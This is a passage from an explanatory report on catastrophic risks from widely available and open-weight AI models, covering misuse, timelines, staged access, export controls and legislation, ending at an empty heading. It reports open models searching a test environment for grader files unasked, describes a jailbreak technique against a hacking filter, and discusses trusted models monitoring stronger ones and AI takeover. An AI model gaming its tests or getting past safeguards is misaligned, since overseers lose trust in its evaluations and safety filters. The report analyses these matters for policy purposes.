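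Yet the same framework describes two ways that publishing a model could plausibly make loss of control more likely. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, even if the user doesn't intend it. When someone finds a flaw in a published model, the fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. The lack of direct evidence is unsurprising, since nobody monitors most copies.

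In Reflection AI's biology tests, two open-weight models, Beam and Inkling 1T, searched their test environment for files that might reveal how a grader would score them, though nobody had asked them to. They found nothing useful, and this was far from a loss of control. But anyone can now give these models access to more important systems.

The strongest reason to doubt that this leads to catastrophe is that open-weight models trail the frontier. A runaway system would need hardware and money, and it would face governments and companies with newer AI. A system as capable as the best AI of 2027 might be very dangerous that year but manageable in 2029, when many defenders have stronger AI. As with deliberate misuse, this argument is much weaker for a pandemic than for hacking.

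### Would solving alignment be enough?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for work on quantum computing, argued in a 2025 essay that much of the danger from advanced AI would remain even if alignment research succeeded in making AI systems do what people want. In Nielsen's view, the danger comes from the power that a deep understanding of nature gives to whoever has it, whether a machine or a person using one. Advanced AI might discover what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause mass destruction. Alignment could also bring such systems sooner, since an AI that behaves well is easier to sell.

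Seth Herd makes a different argument for a similar worry in a 2024 LessWrong post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Herd assumes that developers build AI that follows its owner's orders, and that nobody stops such systems from spreading. Many people would then own an AI that can improve itself. An owner who secretly built up the strongest system and attacked first might win. Even peaceful owners would therefore have reason to fear waiting, and sooner or later a vicious one would attack. Herd considers this outcome frighteningly likely but not inevitable.

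Aligning an AI to refuse orders to commit mass murder may be enough to protect the public while a developer controls the system. But if the weights are public, someone can retrain the model to obey, so alignment would protect the public only if the model's refusals could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

The main reply to Nielsen and Herd is that many well-defended actors can check one another. If thousands of companies, cities and governments have comparable AI, anyone who tries to seize power faces all of them. Tse and colleagues make a milder version of this argument: open-weight models spread power more widely and reduce dependence on any single point of failure. Keeping advanced AI in a few hands is also dangerous, because those few could abuse it.

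The argument that wide access protects people is much stronger for conquest than for destruction. Someone who wants to rule has to overcome everyone else, and they can organize to resist, but someone who releases a virus can do harm without overcoming anyone, however well everyone else behaves. Deterrence also works poorly against an attacker whom nobody can identify or who does not expect to survive. Wide access could therefore make tyranny less likely while making mass murder easier. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether there are cheap, destructive methods that defenders cannot block, and nobody knows that yet.

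### How firm is the evidence?

| Threat | Measured so far | Still inferred | Needs abilities not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Large gains for novices on digital tasks, no clear gain in completing laboratory work | Greater help for trained people, and success in a real attack | AI that gives a novice an expert's practical skill |
| Radiological attack | Better plans on paper | That the plans would work | Probably none |
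| Cyberattack | Working attacks in tests, and one large campaign with a closed model | That many attacks would combine into a catastrophe | For the worst cases, reliable attacks on well-defended systems |
| Loss of control | Minor unrequested behavior in tests | That careless operators would make it more likely | AI that can withstand an organized effort to shut it down |
| "Recipes for ruin" | Nothing | That such methods exist | AI that can discover them |

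The evidence that open-weight models can do dangerous work is strongest for hacking, but hacking also has the weakest link to thousands of deaths. A successful biological attack could clearly be catastrophic, though the measured help that models give novices in the laboratory is small. Biology still deserves the most concern over a decade, because the main obstacle for attackers is practical skill, and the best laboratory evidence on how much models help with it comes from models that are already more than a year old.

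## How does the risk over ten years or more differ from the near-term risk?

A small annual risk adds up over time. If the chance that someone causes a catastrophe with widely available AI is 1% in any given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% over three years and 18% over twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real annual risk.

### How a yearly risk adds up

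The yearly chance will probably change as more people get access and defenses improve. If it is r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_T)

| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| Grows by a quarter each year | 4% | 29% | 99% |
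| Shrinks by a quarter each year | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The rows barely differ over three years, but over ten the total chance in the worst row is nearly eight times that in the best. If the yearly chance shrinks by a quarter each year, the total never passes about 4%, however long the period, because the yearly chances add up to only 4%. The 99% figure is not realistic, because the yearly chance would have reached 69% by then and governments would surely have reacted long before.

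Wider access raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and better defenses lower it. Suppose the number of people with a dangerous capability doubles every year. If defenders cut the chance that an attack succeeds by 37.5% a year, the risk still grows by a quarter each year, since 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. If they cut it by 62.5% a year, the risk shrinks by a quarter each year. Defenders can therefore make large improvements every year and still lose ground if access widens faster than defenses improve.

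Access to any one capability can't widen forever. Once everyone who wants it has it, even slow improvements in defense reduce the risk from that capability. But the most advanced models keep gaining new capabilities, and each then starts to spread.

In the model, delaying access by three years lowers the chance of catastrophe within ten years from 29% to 14%, if the risk grows by a quarter each year once access begins. The chance is back to 29% by year thirteen, unless defenders use the extra three years to get ahead.

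It will take a long time to learn from experience which row of the table is right. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 90%. If it starts at 1% and grows by a quarter each year, the chance is still 71%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the next ten will pass without one.

### State risks and step risks

State risks last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, while step risks come from moving into a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits this distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk adds up over time, so an asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes. People therefore have a reason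 to end a state risk as soon as they can, but hurrying a step may make it either safer or more dangerous.

The entry treats human-made dangers as mostly step risks, with AI as perhaps the clearest example. That description fits an AI takeover, which depends largely on how well developers handle the arrival of systems that could carry one out. It fits wide access less well. Once the public has a model that can help make a deadly virus, the danger continues every year until other defenses make that help useless. New releases can also bring step risks. The weeks after a strong hacking model comes out may be the most dangerous, because software makers have not yet fixed the flaws it can find.

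The risks of AI takeover and catastrophic misuse can call for opposite policies. Suppose the world could make the arrival of transformative AI safer by waiting five more years. At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse, the wait would add about 5 percentage points of risk. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, waiting would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of takeover by more than that. But a takeover would probably be worse, since it might be permanent while society could recover from most attacks, so a smaller cut could justify the wait.

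### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A state risk, which lasts as long as the conditions that cause it, could continue indefinitely if some kinds of destruction are easy and have no good defense. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

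Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government that discovered this could try to ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would find the same method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people worldwide.

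The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law
- no dependable mechanism solves global problems that require countries to cooperate
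- people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. So even if the hypothesis is false, wide access to AI could still lead to catastrophes that kill thousands or millions.

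Bostrom describes other vulnerabilities besides easy destruction. A technology could give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or give millions of people a reason to each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. It could also carry a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late.

The more harm an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. Civilization might well survive if such a team could produce one small nuclear bomb, but would probably be gone within a few years if the team could produce a disease that kills billions. AI could therefore create this kind of vulnerability by helping a small team for a year, even if it couldn't turn a novice into an expert in an afternoon. This assumes that such a disease is possible and that nothing else stops the team.

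Bostrom also explains why modestly reducing the number of would-be destroyers might not help much. Nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilization with a given black-ball technology. The number might be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five factors of ten. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, halving the number of would-be destroyers covers only 0.3 of those five factors, which removes about 6% of the risk. Bostrom's own figure is 5% or 10%.

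The same arithmetic applies to halving the number of people with access. The result differs from that of the simple model above, where halving the number of potential attackers roughly halves the risk, because the assumptions differ. The simple model assumes that attempts are rare and usually fail, which seems closer to today's situation, while Bostrom's estimate assumes that an ordinary person can already kill at least a million people. Keeping a capability from most people therefore reduces the risk much more before the capability becomes that easy to use.

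A vulnerability can close if protection becomes affordable or if people lose the ability to do the damage. Bostrom thinks delay is useful, especially if protective technologies can arrive before the destructive ones. In the first few years a dangerous method may need special equipment and training, so screening the staff of certain laboratories could help. But delay doesn't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over protection. For such cases Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance, including mass surveillance. His paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues only that nobody has grounds to be confident the hypothesis is false.

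### Can progress supply its own antidotes?

The most direct criticism of the urn model is that later inventions can make earlier ones harmless. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could neutralize an engineered virus. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, slower progress delays the antidotes.

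Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 4 and a defense against it in year 10. If all progress went twice as fast, they would arrive in years 2 and 5, and the dangerous period would last three years instead of six. If the risk of catastrophe during that period were 1% a year, the total risk would fall from about 6% to about 3%. But if faster progress also spread the dangerous technology faster and so doubled the yearly risk, the total would still be about 6%.

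A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that inventing an antidote is not the same as deploying it. Someone needs to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while many defenses have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok replied that an antidote counts only if it is cheap enough: a virus that costs $5 per infection might require a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. This reply makes the argument more consistent, but the argument now depends on a stronger assumption, that every dangerous technology has a cheap antidote. Tabarrok gives no strong reason to believe this about the worst technologies.

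Michael Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but sees a range of possibilities between a vulnerable world and a friendly one. In a friendly world, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that how vulnerable a world is depends partly on its present condition, not only on the laws of physics. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another that is already immune. People can therefore make their world less vulnerable even if they can't remove the dangerous knowledge.

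Nielsen also shows how a vulnerable world could look safe for a long time. The example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen in it. The fire could then spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have been safe only because they didn't know this chemistry, and advanced AI might quickly supply that kind of knowledge.

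In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the group of people who would do the damage (the "apocalyptic residual") is not fixed, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies help to create it. The example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example can't show how common such people are, but the number of potential attackers could change over a decade or two, and policies that radicalize people could increase it. Ćirković also proposes a systematic map of possible technologies, so that researchers could recognize some catastrophic ones ("black balls") before anyone develops them.

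### When more investment helps the defender

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of conflict to study which side gains if AI makes both attackers and defenders more productive. In two of its models, a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender.

In the software model, a system has *N* flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds *A* of them at random. The defender independently finds *D* of them and repairs them. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can still exploit is

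S = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose an attacker and a defender put the same effort into searching for the same 100 flaws. If each finds 10, they will mostly have found different ones, and the attacker has about 9 to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has about 9 again, and once the defender has found all 100, the attacker has none. More attackers or better tools would then make no difference, so wide access would no longer add any danger.

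In missile defense, by contrast, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow, because the defender never reaches a point where nothing gets through. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and any missile that gets past hits the ship. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, about one hits. If the enemy fires 1,000 and the ship fires 1,000 interceptors, about 100 hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defender could stop every missile only by surrounding the ship with so many interceptors that they virtually formed a wall, and those interceptors would probably get in each other's way.

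Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, but these seem to have features of both models. A vaccine made after an outbreak begins protects against one virus, but an attacker can choose another, and a single success could be catastrophic, which is closer to the missile case. A defense that works against many viruses, such as very good protective equipment, could produce something like saturation if enough people used it. Additional spending on defense will therefore help much more if it goes to broad protection than if it goes to one threat at a time.

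The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every flaw the defender finds stops being useful to the attacker. In practice, companies keep writing new software with new flaws, and many customers install patches late or never. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

They also found that defenders do better when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. This could become more common if everyone uses similar AI models. A software company that searches its unreleased code with a public model may find many of the flaws that criminals using the same model would have found. Wide access could then help defenders, but only those who run such searches.

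### When will transformative AI arrive?

All of this assumes that the world stays recognizable for ten or twenty years. Transformative AI could end the vulnerable period by supplying far better defenses, or replace it with something worse.

Experts disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues for considering a wide range of dates rather than choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. He estimates when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be capable of taking over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

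Even people who expect advanced AI soon often give wide ranges for when it will arrive. According to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

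Ord notes that over five years, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5. Forecasters still disagree widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast is 2032 for AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person, while the researcher Ege Erdil's is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. According to Ord, Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023 and Kokotajlo's has moved later.

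These forecasts concern different achievements, so their dates are not strictly comparable. Not every estimate has moved dramatically. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2040 of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Ord's median forecast, made twelve years after that survey, is close to 2040.

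The width of Ord's range matters a great deal for misuse. If the 1% yearly risk lasts until transformative AI arrives and then ends, the accumulated risk is about 3% for a wait of 3 years, 11% for a wait until 2038, and 63% for a wait of 100 years. We shouldn't expect the rate to stay constant for a century, but the longer the wait, the more important it is to reduce the rate.

### Three worlds: 2027, 2035 and 2045

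*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research organization, studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

If AI research is automated in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely do it first. Progress would then speed up sharply, when governments have made little use of AI and no binding international agreement exists. If it happens in 2035, the leader might be another company, a government project or China, and AI at least as good as the models of early 2026 will have had about a decade to spread through society. If it happens in 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would also probably be slower in the later scenarios, which would give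 institutions more time to react.

The table gives two researchers' separate estimates of how well each world would avoid certain disasters over roughly the next century, assuming that AI does not take over.

| Chance of avoiding | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or bioweapons | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |

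"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. The risk of other catastrophes is higher in the later worlds, partly because the dangerous period before superintelligence lasts longer. The 2045 figures are 2 to 3 percentage points worse than the 2027 figures, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points per extra year. That is well below the illustrative 1%, but the researchers counted only disasters that cause extinction or damage civilization enough to worsen the far future, which would probably exclude an attack that killed 100,000 people.

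After adding guesses about whose values would shape the future and how wisely people would use their power, the researchers rated the 2035 world 30 to 50% more valuable than the 2027 world and 55 to 90% more valuable than the 2045 one. The 90% should be nearer 75%, because one researcher's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. The precise numbers matter little, since the researchers call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on another day could easily have favored the shortest timeline.

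Forethought also tentatively favors wider diffusion of AI before AI research is automated. Experience with AI could help governments make better decisions, and AI could strengthen defenses against disease even as it lets more people develop bioweapons. Forethought does not try to measure the expected benefit, and its judgment is about how well prepared society as a whole would be, so it doesn't show that publishing any particular model would be safe.

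One of the researchers measures the danger in "person-years", the number of people who could make a superweapon multiplied by how long they could do so. If 1,000 people could misuse a capability in the first year and their number doubled every year, the first three years would contain 7,000 person-years of access and the first ten about a million. Forethought's case for diffusion therefore depends heavily on defenses becoming available early.

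### If transformative AI comes soon

If AI can do all AI research within a year or two, misuse by the public has little time to accumulate. The greater dangers are that the most advanced systems escape control, or that a company or government uses them to seize power. Forethought expects takeover to be more likely when progress is fast, because developers would rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and a model only a few months old would be less able to check its successor.

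A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage in AI within months could go ahead despite a risk of catastrophe, rather than take the time to rule it out. Bostrom imagines a similar choice in the American atomic bomb project. If its leaders had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to rule it out, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

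Stealing model weights also becomes more valuable to a state. The public can wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up, but a government may believe that those months will determine who leads. If automated research made the frontier advance ten times as fast, a competitor four months behind would be missing what used to be 40 months of progress. Stolen weights could close that gap at once if the thief had enough computing power to use them.

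Nuclear history gives a rough comparison for a lead in AI. The United States had the only atomic bombs for about four years before the Soviet Union tested its own. According to Bostrom, the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without their spies. That lead made a limited difference to the Cold War, which lasted for decades. A lead of the same length in AI could matter far more if progress became very fast, because the leader might be able to use the time to make its advantage permanent.

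A leader with such an advantage might protect everyone by repairing software flaws across the world, developing defenses against engineered diseases and helping states agree on a stable division of power. Forethought suggests that the danger of pandemics might fall once superintelligence develops preventive measures, and the danger of war might fall once one country is dominant or several have better ways to cooperate. Other people's access to older and weaker models would then be much less dangerous.

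The same power could make the leader impossible to resist. A system that can find people preparing an attack can also find people organizing an opposition, and whoever controls enough capable AI needs the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials. One of Forethought's researchers estimated that if the United States became dominant, the risk of a coup would be 22% in the 2027 world, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. If China became dominant, the estimated risk of extreme concentration of power was about 50% at any date. These are also guesses, but they illustrate how having less time is likely to leave fewer checks on the leader in place when they are needed.

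### What reverses if it takes longer

| Issue | Transformative AI by about 2028 | Transformative AI in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | A small part of the total risk | A much larger part, unless defenses improve |
| A lag of a few months in public access | May last through the decisive period | Ends long before the decisive period |
| Theft of weights by a state | May decide who leads | Mostly speeds up what the state would build itself |
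| Likely leader | A current American company | Uncertain, with China a serious possibility |
| Most useful defenses | Those ready now | Those that take years to build may be better |

Ord uses a description of 2035 to warn against plans that depend on today's leaders. Today's kind of language model did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. The next nine years could bring different leading companies, high unemployment, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a Chinese chip industry that export controls helped create. People who now warn of sudden transformation might also lose credibility if it hasn't happened by then.

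Restrictions on access are less likely to be enough over ten years or more, because a delay of a year or two covers only a small part of that time. Harm from public misuse would then depend less on whether a few leading companies behave well and more on how easily ordinary hospitals, water companies and health agencies can defend themselves.

Defenders have to start work before they know when transformative AI will arrive. Ord gives about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, so a defensive project that takes five years has about an 80% chance of being ready first. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that finishes in January 2033 has only about a 37% chance of being ready first. A project that finishes later can still be useful, since protection against an engineered disease, for example, helps in every year when someone might release one.

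## Can dangerous models be kept from general release?

Developers and governments can try to keep a dangerous capability from the public by limiting who may use the model, forbidding anyone to publish its weights, or training it so that it never gains the capability. The controls they have tried so far held for weeks or months. Some could hold for years, but only if they covered nearly every developer able to build such a model.

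Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call restrictions on access to AI capabilities "capabilities interventions". Other measures apply later, by limiting the damage from misuse or punishing the offender. The earlier a measure applies, the more legitimate use it tends to block. For example, a model that refuses to write about violence can't help a crime novelist. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer the later measures where they work. They think restricting access is most justified when the possible harm is severe, other measures are weak, and the restriction has little effect on legitimate users. Biological weapons fit this description better than hacking, because punishing the culprit doesn't end a pandemic and blocking help with these weapons affects few legitimate users.

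### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to a small, vetted group. It watches how they use the model, improves its filters, and then admits more people. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but eventually published the weights. The developer of a closed model can stop at any stage or return to the previous one.

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos, which it announced in April 2026. It offered the model only to selected American organizations, according to Shen (2026). Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and some people warned that it might also make biological weapons easier to develop. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Mythos found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in the operating system OpenBSD and the video-processing program FFmpeg. Defenders with early access could repair such flaws before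 attackers had an equally good tool.

By June, Anthropic was selling a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with strong filters. Anthropic's teams and outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had together spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. They found none that worked for a wide range of hacking requests, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. The company planned to make every jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate successful ones. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much.

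The restriction on Mythos gave defenders only a short head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have matched it about seven months later. R Street asks whether restricting one company's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Seven months still helps defend against hacking, because a software maker can often repair a known flaw within weeks, but it helps much less in biology, where new defenses can take years to reach most people.

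On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This condition is more sensible than a fixed date, but Anthropic judges for itself when the filters are good enough. The pause also costs it sales while its competitors can still release their own models. A voluntary pause by one company will probably last months rather than years.

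### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

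The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

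Most of the public information about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The article considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis for the order. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a license for any activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often does this to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used the power so broadly. The order also treated access to a hosted model as an export, although users receive the model's answers and not its weights.

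Just Security reported that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a link to an earlier dispute in which the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The two sides negotiated a settlement. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government thus gained considerable influence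 over releases without a new law.

The ban lasted 18 days. According to Lawfare, it was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips, and foreign developers used it to advertise their own models. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later, and a Japanese developer promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Lawfare sees all three as responses to the American order. The order could only have affected their timing and marketing, since such models can't be trained in a few days, but it gave foreign customers a good reason to want weights that no government could disable.

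### Where export controls can reach published weights

The American government can shut down a closed model in an evening, but it has much less power over an open-weight one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licenses for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the rule would have covered fewer closed models each time a stronger open-weight model was released. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the American government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

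Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. A government has the most control before publication, when it can require a license from a company in its own territory, but this doesn't restrict foreign companies. Once the files are public, a government can still put pressure on the websites that distribute them and the data centers that run them.

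The data centers are the more promising target, because most people would have to rent the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3. If the large cloud companies in many countries refused to run a particular model, casual users would lose access to it, but attackers with their own hardware could still run it. The restriction would weaken quickly, because the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card are only about a year behind the frontier. Control over hosting could therefore delay some misuse by about a year, and by less if hosts in other countries ignored the restriction.

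An earlier article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that governments should instead assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends this kind of assessment for every advanced model. In it, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. National AI safety institutes would set the danger thresholds and test methods, and developers would present a structured argument, called a safety case, that their model stays within those thresholds. Formal international standards would be better, but standards bodies work too slowly to keep up with AI.

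Özcan and colleagues' main argument is that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish may resemble one that another company publishes with little testing. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those tests do not correspond to Anthropic's tests of danger, so the example does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, but no one was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

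A developer could also offer a model only through its own service for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI already does this briefly. It launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the next model on October 24 and promised the weights by November 4. A required wait of six months would give outside testers time to examine a model, and the developer time to see how people misuse it, while the developer can still withdraw the model.

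### What the law requires

No major law yet sets up tiers like these. The EU AI Act comes closest. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release. Özcan and colleagues explain that it emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to companies that build on a model.

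American states have passed laws that mainly require disclosure. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes stronger powers that members of Congress have proposed.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
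| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
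| SAFE AI Act | Draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others |

Requiring approval before release would matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the government could not recall the weights once they were published. Liability could have a similar effect, since a company that would have to pay for any harm people did with its open-weight model might decide not to publish the weights. But either rule would work poorly against a developer with no business or assets in the United States.

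The California and New York laws also depend on thresholds that will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and their main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with rich investors and few customers could therefore publish a very capable model without facing these duties. As algorithms improve, the same capability also takes less training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, ten times the threshold. The compute needed would fall below the threshold in about 3.1 years if it shrinks 2.1-fold a year, in 2.2 years if it shrinks 2.8-fold, and in ten months at the much faster catch-up rate of 16-fold.

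Legislators can lower the threshold, but each reduction adds more developers to supervise. A rule based on tests of dangerous abilities would not go out of date in this way, but it would also have to cover a growing number of developers.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had moved toward banning open-weight models from particular countries and requiring labels showing where a model comes from. The House Homeland Security Committee report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen want to avoid a repeat by building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are in use, and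 setting lasting rules with allies.

The comparison makes sense for dependence and espionage. A government can tell its contractors and power companies which models to use, and such a rule could last for decades. It would do little about misuse by the public, because it wouldn't stop a criminal or terrorist from downloading a Chinese model. A ban on all American use would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, which are the least likely to misuse a model. It might reduce the risk indirectly by giving Chinese developers less commercial reason to publish their models, but they have plenty of users outside the United States.

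### China's choice

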